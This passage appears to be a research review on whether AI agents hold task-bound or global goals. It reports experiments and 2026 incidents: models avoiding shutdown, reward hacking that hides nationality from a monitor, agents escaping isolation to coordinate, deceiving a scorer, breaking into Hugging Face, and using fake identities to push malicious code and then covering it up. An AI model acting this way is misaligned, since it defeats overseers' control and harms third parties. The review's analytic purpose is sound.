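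Suppose the assistant values an hour at $20 when it books flights and $60 when it arranges repairs. It will choose a flight that takes an hour longer to save $30, and pay $50 extra for a repair that takes an hour less. The user ends up with the same free time and $20 less. Unless an hour is worth more to the user on the day of the repair, these choices would be evidence against a single objective that covers both tasks.

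Training a model offers another way to test whether its choices fit one utility function. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B to have a β of 0.0045, and measured 0.00456 on portfolios it hadn't seen. They leave open whether risk preferences like these hold beyond portfolio choice. If the trained model also became more cautious about tight flight connections, for example, training on one narrow task would have changed a trade-off it makes elsewhere.

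Finding the same rate in every task would be weaker evidence for a global objective, because an assistant could always value the user's time at $40 an hour and still have goals that end with each task. We would still need to test whether it would book a slightly worse flight to get a much better result on a later repair.

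## Whether AI models pursue one goal consistently when they act

A language model that ranks outcomes consistently when questioned may still act erratically during a task, so researchers also study how models act. They give a model the same task many times to see whether it fails the same way each time, assign it a goal to see whether it keeps pursuing that goal, or train it to have a goal of limited scope and check whether the goal stays limited. Some of these experiments test predictions from the earlier table comparing the two models of an agent's goals.

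### Splitting a model's error in two

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked how very capable models are likely to fail. A model might steadily pursue a goal its developers didn't intend, or it might act so inconsistently that its mistakes serve no goal at all. To find out how much each kind of failure contributes, they split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

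Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how much the answers differ between runs. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake in every run, and 1 if its answers vary but are right on average.

Suppose a coding agent's work has to pass two tests, and we score a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. One agent always passes the first test and always fails the second. Summed over both tests, its bias² is 1 and its variance is 0, so its error is 1 and its error-incoherence is 0. Another agent passes each test in half of its runs. Its average score on each test is 0.5, so its bias² and variance are both 0.25 per test. Its total error is also 1, but half of that is variance, so its error-incoherence is 0.5.

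Hägele and colleagues used this calculation for SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix reported faults in real software. For multiple-choice questions, they asked models for the probability that each option was correct, and used a version of the split designed for probabilities. That version can give a surprisingly low error-incoherence to a model whose answers vary widely between runs. Suppose a question has two options, and a model gives the right one a probability of 0.8 in half its runs and 0.2 in the other half. Its average probability for the right answer is 0.5, which is far from certainty, so most of its error counts as bias and its error-incoherence is only about 0.24.

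The multiple-choice questions came from GPQA (hard science questions), MMLU, and a collection of AI safety questions, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models usually answered each question at least 30 times.

### Reasoning length and model size

Models' errors became less consistent as they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so difficulty alone could explain this. Hägele and colleagues therefore split the runs on each question into a shorter half and a longer half. The longer runs had clearly higher error-incoherence on both GPQA and SWE-bench, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

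This comparison rules out differences in question difficulty as the explanation, but it doesn't show that long reasoning causes inconsistency. A model may instead reason for longer because it is confused. One result supports this interpretation. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4.

Averaging several answers reduced error-incoherence much more reliably. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. If a model has a bias² of 0.2 and a variance of 0.3, averaging six answers cuts the variance to 0.05 and the error-incoherence from 0.6 to 0.2. But an agent that sends emails or deletes files can't usually make six attempts and average them.

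The effect of model size depended on how hard the question was. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy MMLU questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence (the share of error that comes from variance) stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Larger models still made fewer errors at every difficulty level. Error-incoherence can rise even when a model's variance falls, if its bias² falls by a larger proportion. For example, if bias² falls from 0.3 to 0.05 and variance from 0.2 to 0.1, total error drops from 0.5 to 0.15, but error-incoherence rises from 0.4 to 0.67.

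Hägele and colleagues also trained transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to imitate a simple optimisation program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Each network read its current position as a string of digits and wrote out the next step. The researchers then let it follow its own steps, so its mistakes could build up. Larger networks got closer to the lowest point, but their bias shrank faster than their variance, so variance made up a growing share of the remaining error. Hägele and colleagues suggest that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it over many steps.

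They conclude that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, the failures will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a stable wrong goal.

### A fixed goal pursued badly

The imitation optimisers show why high error-incoherence is weak evidence against a fixed goal. They had only one objective to learn, yet their errors still came to consist mostly of variance. Noise can also hide a wrong goal. Suppose a system is meant to keep a room at 20 degrees but has learned to aim for 21, and it controls the heating so poorly that the temperature varies around 21 with a standard deviation of 3. The bias² is 1 and the variance is 9, so the error-incoherence is 0.9, even though the system has one fixed but wrong goal. Averaging the temperature over 900 independent days makes the one-degree bias clear, because the standard deviation of the average is only a tenth of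 a degree.

An agent could also pursue a different wrong goal in every task, carry each one out perfectly, and have an error-incoherence of 0, because the measure only compares runs of the same question. It therefore cannot show whether a model pursues one objective across several tasks.

Scoring by tests adds another problem, because on a single pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence always equals the share of runs that pass. An agent that fails every run for a different reason scores 0, as though it kept making the same mistake, and an agent that improves from passing 10% of the time to passing 50% gets a higher incoherence score. SWE-bench tasks have many tests, which makes the scores less crude, but they still reflect which tests the code failed, not what the agent was trying to do.

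These findings also depend on tasks with set answers. For open-ended safety questions, Hägele and colleagues could measure only how much a model's answers varied, because calculating bias requires a right answer. They believe that their tasks gave models little chance to learn a badly specified objective, and they worry that as models improve, bias will come to dominate where developers reward the wrong thing. Arguments about dangerous goals mostly concern such cases. The three commercial models also date from 2025, so the trends may not hold for later ones.

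Hägele and colleagues give a general reason to expect incoherence: only a tiny share of all possible systems optimise a fixed objective. This argument has the same weakness as the earlier counts of reward functions that favour seeking power, because developers work hard to train models that finish what they start.

### Measuring goal-directedness

In 2024, MacDermott and colleagues defined a system as goal-directed to the extent that we can predict its choices by assuming that it pursues a goal. This resembles Fernandez's proposal about treating a system as an expected utility maximiser, but it lets a system be more or less goal-directed. The system that aims for 21 degrees would count as fairly goal-directed, because knowing its target helps us predict whether it will turn the heating up or down, even though it often makes the wrong choice.

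Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to measure the same property without naming the goal. They ask how much more often a policy would arise from solving a randomly chosen reward function than from choosing actions at random:

G(π) = P(π given a random reward function) / P(π given random actions)

In the earlier example, an agent can go to a dead end, D, or to a hub that leads to A, B or C. Two first moves and three choices at the hub make six policies, each with a 1/6 chance of arising at random. Going to the hub and then to A is the best policy for 1/4 of reward functions, so its G is 1.5. Each policy that heads for the dead end has a G of 0.5. An agent that wants D and goes straight there therefore scores low, even though it achieves its goal perfectly. G measures whether an agent behaves as most goals would require, which is close to measuring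 whether it keeps its options open.

Xu and Rivera's results fit this interpretation. They trained a classifier to recognise policies that came from solving a reward function in random environments with ten states. The best clue was whether the policy stayed where it was, which goal-directed policies did less often. They also fine-tuned copies of LLaMA-2-7B, a 2023 language model, giving some copies feedback on every piece of text and others feedback on only one. A classifier could use the copies' internal activity to distinguish the two groups, even on a new set of problems. This is some evidence of how a model was trained, but much weaker evidence of what it will pursue.

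In 2025, Everitt and colleagues asked whether language models fully use their abilities when given a goal. A model that does badly at a task may be unable to do it, or may have the ability but not fully use it. Suppose an assistant finds the cheapest flight 90% of the time when asked only for that, and fills in a booking form correctly 90% of the time. If it fully used both abilities and its mistakes were independent, it would book the cheapest flight 81% of the time. If it manages only 60%, it either isn't fully using those abilities or lacks the separate skill of combining the two steps. Even a perfect score would fit both an agent with one fixed global objective and an agent with task-specific goals, because we supplied the goal and watched the agent for only one task.

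### Drift from an assigned goal

An agent's goal has more opportunity to change during a long run. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, made language models the managers of a simulated investment fund. They instructed each model either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it held. Over 30 simulated quarters, the model received news articles and emails that favoured the opposite goal, but none contained an order to switch.

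Researchers measured goal drift by comparing each run with an undisturbed one. If a model invests 80% of its budget in line with its goal when left alone, and 60% under pressure, its drift is 0.2. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 runs in each condition. When the instructions simply stated the goal, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for models told to maximise profits, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for models told to minimise emissions. Drift fell sharply when the instructions added that this was the model's only goal.

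In a harder version, the model had to pursue profits for a while to help it reduce emissions later, then switch back by itself. This is relevant to the table's row on what happens when a task ends, since only a global objective should outlast the task. All the models except Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted substantially, and they drifted more the longer they had pursued profits. They were more likely to keep their old shares than to buy new ones of the wrong kind. In 240 runs, some over 90,000 tokens long (a token is a short piece of text), Sonnet never made a misaligned investment that raised its drift score.

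The drifting models might have come to value profits for their own sake, or they might have been continuing a pattern. To find out, Arike and colleagues replaced everything the model had done in the profit phase with meaningless sentences. The models still drifted, and they drifted more when there were more of these sentences. Meaningless sentences contain no goal for a model to adopt, so continuing a pattern is the better explanation. When the researchers instead used a single repeated token, most models drifted much less, which suggests that distance from the original instructions was not the main cause. Most of the correlations in the test with meaningless sentences were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call its results suggestive.

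*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and more explicit instructions. GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B showed almost no drift over 30 quarters of pressure. But many of them drifted when they took over a fund from GPT-4o mini, which had already abandoned its goal. Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini that doesn't reason first carried on in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In a version of the experiment with a temporary goal, some models invested new money correctly but didn't sell the shares they had inherited.

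Menon and colleagues also tested whether models would follow new instructions. After a model had spent 15 quarters maximising profits, the researchers rewrote its original instructions to tell it to minimise emissions. A model with a task-specific goal should adopt the new one, so a failure to switch could mean that the model was attached to profits. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch when it answered without reasoning first, but usually switched when it reasoned. It therefore more likely overlooked the change than held on to its old goal, especially since no message announced the new instructions.

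The context that determines a language model's goal includes the record of what has already happened, which another model may have written. The goal can therefore change during a task even if the instructions stay the same. The task-specific view allows for this if we count the record as part of the context, but "the task at hand" is then less stable than the user's request. Menon and colleagues found early signs of the same effect in a simulated emergency room, though it depended heavily on the setting.

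### Avoiding shutdown to finish the job

Thorstad discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that its next request for a problem would run a script to shut it down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown and kept solving problems in 88% to 95% of runs. When the researchers asked the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

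Because the shutdown would have interrupted unfinished work, this behaviour fits both accounts of an agent's goals. In a follow-up by Rajamanoharan and Nanda at Google DeepMind, resistance disappeared in the three models tested when the instructions explained how to carry out the shutdown. It also disappeared when the researchers told the models they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. If the models had been protecting their own futures, this should have given them more reason to resist. Their behaviour looks more like an attempt to finish the maths. However, a model with a global objective might also accept being replaced if it expected its successor to pursue the same objective more effectively.

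### Training agents to ignore later rewards

The experiments described so far look for goals that a model already has. Developers can also try to limit an agent's goals in training and test whether its behaviour changes as the theory predicts. In *MONA*, researchers at Google DeepMind did this by comparing myopic training with an overseer's approval to ordinary reinforcement learning. Both methods used the same rewards, so the only difference was whether later rewards affected earlier actions.

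In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash read a description of a programming task, wrote tests for it, and then wrote a program to pass those tests. The model could make its next step easier by writing easy tests, much like the assistant that can persuade its user to set an easier task on Tuesday. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer. Its programs passed them and earned high rewards, but did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. With myopic training, the model earned less reward but wrote better programs. The researchers trained ten copies with each method.

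This is evidence about the table's row on steering future tasks, though a cleaner test is possible. In the table, steering counts as a sign of a wider objective only if it lowers the agent's score on the present task. Here the model earned points for valid and correct tests, and easy tests can be both, so it could steer while losing few points. The comparison between the two training methods makes up for this. Models trained with each method tried easy tests at some point, but only those that could gain from the later reward learned to keep writing them.

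In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only its summary. A separate model penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers rigged the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet almost never incurred a penalty. It had learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, its performance dropped sharply, while the myopic model's stayed the same.

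A third experiment used a grid where an agent earned 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 points for every step. A camera ended the episode once it detected a box going in. By pushing one box in front of the camera, the agent could get both boxes into the hole, which raised its score if it took fewer than 100 extra steps. Agents that took enough later steps into account learned to block the camera, but the myopic agent didn't. Even with large errors added to the overseer's judgements, there was a horizon long enough for the agent to do well and short enough for it to leave the camera alone.

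The protection disappeared when the overseer's judgement depended on results. In the loan task, the researchers based approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model made from the summary, and the agent learned to signal nationality to the copy. Myopic training also doesn't prevent single-step cheating, such as a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers without solving the problem. An agent could still scheme over several steps if it had learned to do so elsewhere. *MONA* doesn't recommend the method for present systems, because it can reduce performance and today's risks are limited.

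### Training agents not to care how long they run

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) first tried to train very simple agents in a small grid to be neutral about run length. An agent had four moves, or eight if it pressed a button. The best coin it could reach was worth 2 in a four-move run and 3 in an eight-move run. Some agents received ordinary rewards for coins, while others received the reward described earlier, which is smaller when an agent repeatedly chooses the same length.

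The researchers measured neutrality by the entropy of the agent's choices, −Σ p × log₂(p), where p is the probability of each length. With two lengths, neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Usefulness again covers only the coins available at the length the agent chose.

| Reward | Average neutrality | Average usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.94 |
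| Less for repeating a length | 0.99 | 0.90 |

An agent that chose the long run about 97% of the time would have a neutrality of 0.20. The neutral agents learned to collect coins about as quickly as the others, which Thornley and colleagues take as a sign that agents can gain the safety benefit with little extra training. But Thorstad's objection about forgone coins applies here too. An agent that collects 3 points half the time and 2 points the other half averages 2.5, a sixth less than one that always presses the button.

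The reward can also work when the designer's estimates are somewhat wrong. When Thornley and colleagues stopped adjusting for the coins' values and made one coin worth between one-tenth and ten times as much as the other, neutrality stayed above 0.5. A neutrality of 0.5 is still quite lopsided, since it means the agent chooses one length 89% of the time.

These agents trained and ran in the same grid, so they could have memorised it. Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 with new layouts. The two training algorithms gave neutrality scores of 0.75 and 0.77, and usefulness scores of 0.74 and 0.75. The usefulness scores were 11% and 18% higher than those of agents with ordinary rewards, perhaps because choosing at random kept the networks from fitting the training grids too closely. Cullen and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model on written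 descriptions of grids, each with five possible plans. On new descriptions, the model always picked the best plan for the run length it chose, and its neutrality was 0.96, which corresponds to a split of about 62 to 38 between short and long runs.

For safety, whether an agent will give something up to influence how long it runs matters more than whether it chooses at random between lengths. According to the theory, an agent trained this way will refuse to do so. A later version of the work by Cullen and colleagues tests this with two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, neither of which had seen such offers in training. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the behaviour in the row on steering, because the model has to give something up now to change what happens later.

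| Result | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where paying was the most likely choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

The training clearly carried over to the new situation, but the model still sometimes pays, which a fully neutral agent would never do. How people use the model determines which row of the table matters more. If it always takes its most likely option, it will hardly ever pay. If it picks options according to their probabilities, as language models often do, Qwen will still pay about three times in ten. Over ten independent offers at that probability, it has about a 97% chance of accepting at least one.

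None of these experiments covers the table's rows on trade-offs between tasks and on acquiring resources, but similar prompts could test them. Researchers could offer a model computing time that it can use only on a later task, in exchange for points on its present one. If its goal is confined to the present task, it should refuse any amount of time. If it accepts, researchers could vary what each task is worth and see whether it exchanges points between them at a steady rate.

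## What deployed AI systems show

In the experiments with grids and investment funds, researchers decided what an agent could do and what might draw it away from its task. Companies now give agents real tools and let them work for days at a time. These deployments allow some checks on the theory, although nobody sets them up to reveal what kind of goal an agent has. We can compare Drexler's 2019 forecast of what form advanced AI would take with later products. In the summer of 2026, agents working on assigned tasks did things nobody had authorised, and investigators could read the reasoning the agents had written as they worked.

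### A world of services

Drexler called his model Comprehensive AI Services. He expected developers to automate one kind of work after another, including AI research, until services covered nearly every task and some developed new services on request. People could then get superhuman results by combining services, and would have little use for a single agent that did everything. Ngo (2019) discussed the model with Drexler and, in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, described each service as myopic, with a bounded task and bounded resources.

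Drexler also argued that a system of services need not act as one agent, even if every service in it is a perfect maximiser. Suppose one service translates documents, and another earns a point for each mistake it finds in the translations. The second service scores higher when the first does worse. Neither service's utility function describes their combined output, which depends on how developers connect them. Similarly, the company board had cyclic preferences even though each director's preferences were consistent.

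A system of services can therefore avoid acting as one agent, but it might still act as one if the services colluded against their users. Drexler thought such collusion would be fragile and easy to disrupt. Developers could give the services different abilities, knowledge and roles, and have some of them criticise the others' work without remembering earlier interactions.

### Why agents might win

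Ngo accepted part of the forecast. He thought AI services would probably replace people in most mentally demanding jobs well before anyone built one system better than humans at nearly everything. But he saw a dilemma in the rest, because powerful services are hard to make safe individually, and weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

One reason is that complex tasks don't always split into parts. To write his comments, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind. He had formed it from conversations and reading, and it changed as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote the comments. A unified system might also have parts, but Drexler's model requires each service to do a specific, known task. Ngo expected systems that learned their own internal divisions to do better, as they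 already did on simpler tasks. Many services would also need the same abilities, so building them once would be more efficient.

Competition would also push people out of the process. A company has no reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on the strategy that one AI system recommends or on how another carries it out. Its separate systems may then merge into one that makes decisions by itself, perhaps with an unbounded goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

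The writer Gwern Branwen made a related argument in 2016 against Karnofsky's idea of tool AI. A person has to act on a tool's advice, so the tool loses to an agent wherever speed matters. A trading firm that has someone approve every order will be slower than one that doesn't, even if both firms would prefer a market in which people approved everything. Gwern added that agents can become more intelligent than tools, because they can choose which data to collect and which calculations to make.

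These are good arguments for expecting general systems that act without approval. They give less reason to expect a global objective, because a trading agent that needs no approval may still have a goal that covers only today's trades. In the shareholder example, the system has an unbounded goal because somebody at the company gave it one.

### One model with many jobs

Drexler revisited his forecast after the release of GPT-4 in 2023. He thought the services model fitted the world quite well, although the technology was unlike anything he had expected. He had imagined specialised systems, but a single language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He admitted that this weakened his argument that a general agent would be much more complicated to build than a set of services. General agents now seemed easier to build than he had thought, and he expected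 that they would probably be developed, though he still saw little need for them.

By 2026, copies of a single model, OpenAI's publicly released GPT-5.6 Sol, were being used for different kinds of work. OpenAI tested it on tens of thousands of simulated programming jobs based on the company's own work, and outside evaluators gave it cybersecurity challenges. Some copies took part in a break-in at another company, and investigators then used other copies to analyse the records of that break-in. Ngo was right that developers would build general abilities once and reuse them, but each copy got its task from its instructions, as the services model would suggest.

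Those instructions usually describe a result and some of the limits on how to reach it. In a July 2026 challenge run by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), agents had to act as cybersecurity experts, break into three connected simulated networks and retrieve a hidden string of characters. OpenAI (2026) explains in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* that the prompt identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems that were out of bounds, but included no rule on how they could use the internet. It had not been clear to AISI that models trained to behave well needed such a rule. A deployed agent's goal in a task therefore comes partly from the prompt and partly from its training, and people can easily assume that one covers what the other leaves out.

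The limits on resources that Drexler described have loosened. The fund-manager agents in the earlier goal drift experiments sometimes ran for over 90,000 tokens. Agents in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 often ran for many millions, and some worked for days. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them in parallel. Drexler noted that developers could choose whether to give models lasting memory or let them communicate, but in this incident the agents found their own ways to retain memory and communicate.

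### The attack on Hugging Face

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the site that hosts AI models, OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. Two worked for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third was the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what they found during six days at OpenAI.

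The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each had to attack a target program through one particular flaw and retrieve a hidden string as proof. According to the instructions, an agent using any other method would fail. But the test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be broken in the required way. Many agents given impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat.

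OpenAI intended to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a place to leave messages for one another. They sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had a way to produce the hidden strings without attacking their targets. But they thought the scorer would read a record of their work and disqualify them for cheating, so they spent days trying to deceive it. Many broke into Hugging Face, hoping to learn how the scorer worked. The scorer never read those records, and any agent could have got a perfect score by submitting the string.

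Wijk and colleagues had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time and label every reason each one gave. The researchers didn't have time to check these labels carefully.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
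| Seeing what turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60% seemed mainly focused on the scorer and about 30% on solutions or other agents' records. This changed the picture of the attack from July, when The Decoder described OpenAI's account as one of agents stealing benchmark solutions. The third row resembles what Omohundro predicted, but agents with either kind of goal may acquire resources during a task.

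Some agents did treat the attack purely as a means. One of them coordinated hundreds of others and hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the test's target programs. It seemed to lose interest when the agents it had sent to look found no connection. The agents worked hard to conceal their cheating from the scorer but rarely wrote about hiding anything from people. An agent with plans beyond the test would have had more reason to worry about people, who could stop or retrain it.

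### Giving up a run for the others

The agents also helped one another, which is harder to explain if each was pursuing a separate task. They shared discoveries that brought them no benefit, and some passed on their notes as their runs were ending. Others volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own attempts. A few set up programs to report on the scorer after they had submitted their answers, though they would no longer be running to read the results.

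Suppose an experiment would eliminate an agent's own chance of passing but raise the chance of each of 300 other agents by one percentage point. If the agent's utility is the total number of passes, it should volunteer even if it is sure to pass, because it gives up one pass and adds three on average. If it counts only its own result, it should refuse if it has any chance of passing, and it is indifferent if it has none.

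Many of the volunteers that Wijk and colleagues quote thought they had already ruined their chances. One had a very large budget left, and other agents urged it to end its run for the sake of an experiment. It finally agreed, writing, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another agent, which had invented the reporting programs, deleted its own shortly before submitting because it was fairly confident of its answer and thought the program could interfere with the scoring. These agents seem to have put their own task first and the others' tasks second, rather than trying to maximize the total number of passes.

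Some agents were exceptions to this pattern and took the same risk without believing that they had already failed. An OpenAI researcher pointed out that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, so they may have applied that training here. They may instead have treated requests from other agents as instructions. Their task would then have changed during the run, much as models in the earlier fund experiment continued what another model had started.

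It is also hard to tell whether the agents' goals outlasted their tasks, because an agent stopped running when it submitted its answer. Most of the agents on the message board stopped at the same time on July 12, apparently because something external shut them down. To test whether a goal persists, we would need to tell an agent that it had passed and then let it keep running. An agent that wanted only its own pass would have nothing left to do, while one that wanted passes in general would go back to helping the others.

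### AISI's nineteen actions

In some runs of AISI's challenge, agents used the internet to attack or deceive real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), evaluators ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
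| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 acted outside its scope in about a fifth of its runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used several invented identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. When someone questioned the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

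AISI concluded that the agent did all this to complete its task and that the deception was a by-product. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the agent believe it couldn't succeed within the permitted scope. This can't be the whole explanation, because agents also went beyond the scope in runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI doesn't know when the agent understood that its actions affected the real world, or to what extent it thought they were part of the exercise.

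Some effects lasted beyond a single run. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol's one offending run also used something another company's agent had left behind. The first agent might have hoped for help with its own run, so its messages don't establish that it cared about later ones. But because agents used what earlier agents had left, the ten runs were not independent, and the rate of one in five for Mythos 5 is less certain than it would normally be with 43 separate trials.

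A similar-looking incident at another testing company, Irregular, probably has a different explanation. OpenAI describes a test in which Irregular told a model that it had no internet access and asked it to attack a fictional target. The target happened to share its name with a real website, and the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. The model broke into the real site, apparently because it thought the site was part of the test, so the incident is weak evidence about the model's goals.

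### Training agents to stay in scope

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a successor to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says in the system card that Astra is better at staying within its authorised scope. On a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks from inside the company, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. Unlike the incident reports, this comparison covers both models on the same kind of work. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article by the security company Socket, cites a larger difference from OpenAI's launch announcement: Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, and Astra never did.

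A task-local goal doesn't by itself restrict an agent's methods, but developers can add restrictions in training, so that finishing the task by attacking the wrong target counts as worse than not finishing it. If the fall from 48% to zero held in general, it would mean that giving a capable agent a hard task doesn't inevitably lead to behaviour like Sol's.

However, Socket notes that the system card also reports less favourable results from outside evaluations, in which Astra attempted simulated attacks on the people who maintain public software and created fake identities. Astra may have learned to respect boundaries as OpenAI's tests present them, but not to extend this to people and projects that its instructions don't mention. OpenAI also acknowledges that a model may recognise when it is being evaluated, which makes good results harder to interpret. Such a model might behave worse in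 ordinary use than in the tests.

### Three readings of the incidents

The simplest reading is that the agents had bounded tasks but put few limits on how they completed them. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) calls such conduct "genie behavior", which suggests a wish granted in a way nobody wanted. This reading is close to AISI's own conclusion. It also fits the coordinator that lost interest in Hugging Face, and the agents' habit of hiding things from the scorer more than from people. It is weakest at explaining why some agents risked their own success to help others.

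Training may instead have produced a drive for high scores. Many agents in the Hugging Face incident knew that they could not solve their task as intended and wanted a pass anyway, so a wish to do the assigned job doesn't describe them well. But wanting to pass one task is still a task-local goal, even if OpenAI didn't intend it. An agent with a global objective would want high scores across tasks and would accept a lower score on one for a higher score on another. The agents that thought they had lost their own chance of passing are weak evidence of this, because they had almost nothing left to give up.

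The timing somewhat supports the idea that the tendency came from training. OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. On July 6, OpenAI erased the messages by replacing the system that held them. It restarted its experiments the next day, and within about a day agents were leaving messages for one another again. The old messages can't have caused this, but the circumstances still could have, since similar agents given similar impossible tasks might find the same solution each time.

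A third possibility is that the agent is inconsistent. Mythos 5 stayed within scope in 34 of its 43 runs in AISI's challenge. If we count an unsanctioned action as an error and take the correct rate of such actions to be zero, its error-incoherence was about 0.79, meaning that most of the error came from differences between runs, though the runs were not all set up alike. Yet within the worst run, the agent worked towards one end over many steps and adapted when people challenged it, so an agent can be unpredictable about whether it breaks the rules and still be systematic once it does.

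The Hugging Face agents were inconsistent about ethics too. Many recognised that the attack was out of scope, and one justified continuing with "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part. When an agent asked the others whether it could email a researcher for access to a data set, one of them forbade it, saying this would be manipulating a real person. The agent that forbade the email had the same label as the one that had found the first way into Hugging Face. A utility function could explain this if it rated an unwanted email as worse than a break-in, but separate rules learned in different settings seem at least as likely an explanation.

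Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main phase of the attack joined in, so inconsistency explains less in this case. The share rose quickly from about 20% after one agent confirmed that the attack could work. Both an agent calculating what would help its own task and an agent copying its peers would join at that point.

These explanations can also apply to different parts of the same incident. An agent may start with a goal limited to its task, cheat because training rewarded high scores, and then join an attack because other agents are doing so. Neither incident gives clear evidence that an agent kept pursuing a single objective across tasks. But the tests were not designed to detect this, and most of the agents had no second task in which it could have appeared.

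### Missing comparisons

OpenAI selected the transcripts for the Hugging Face investigation mainly by searching for agents that had used the message board. This is a sensible way to reconstruct an attack, but it gives a poor estimate of how often agents cheat. If OpenAI launched 30,000 agents and 35% had impossible tasks, that is about 10,500 agents. Even if all 1,200 agents on the message board were among them, they would make up only 11%. The rest might have given up honestly, cheated alone, or never noticed the board. Reading a random sample of their transcripts would help show how many did each.

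We also only know about incidents that somebody noticed. AISI's security team saw unusual data leaving its systems and then reviewed all 122 runs. Agents that leave their scope without such a visible trace are less likely to prompt an investigation. On the other hand, both incidents happened in cybersecurity tests with some of the usual safeguards switched off, so agents doing ordinary work may behave better. AISI found no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. Unnoticed cases would make an estimate of how often agents leave their scope too low, while the test conditions would make it too high, and we don't know which effect is stronger.

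Researchers also can't isolate the causes from these reports alone. To measure the effect of impossible tasks, they could give some agents a solvable version of a task and others an impossible one, and keep everything else the same. To test for a drive towards high scores, they could tell half the agents that nobody would score the attempt. If those agents cheated as often as the others, the score was probably not what they wanted. To measure the influence of peers, researchers could give agents access to a message board on which no one proposes an attack.

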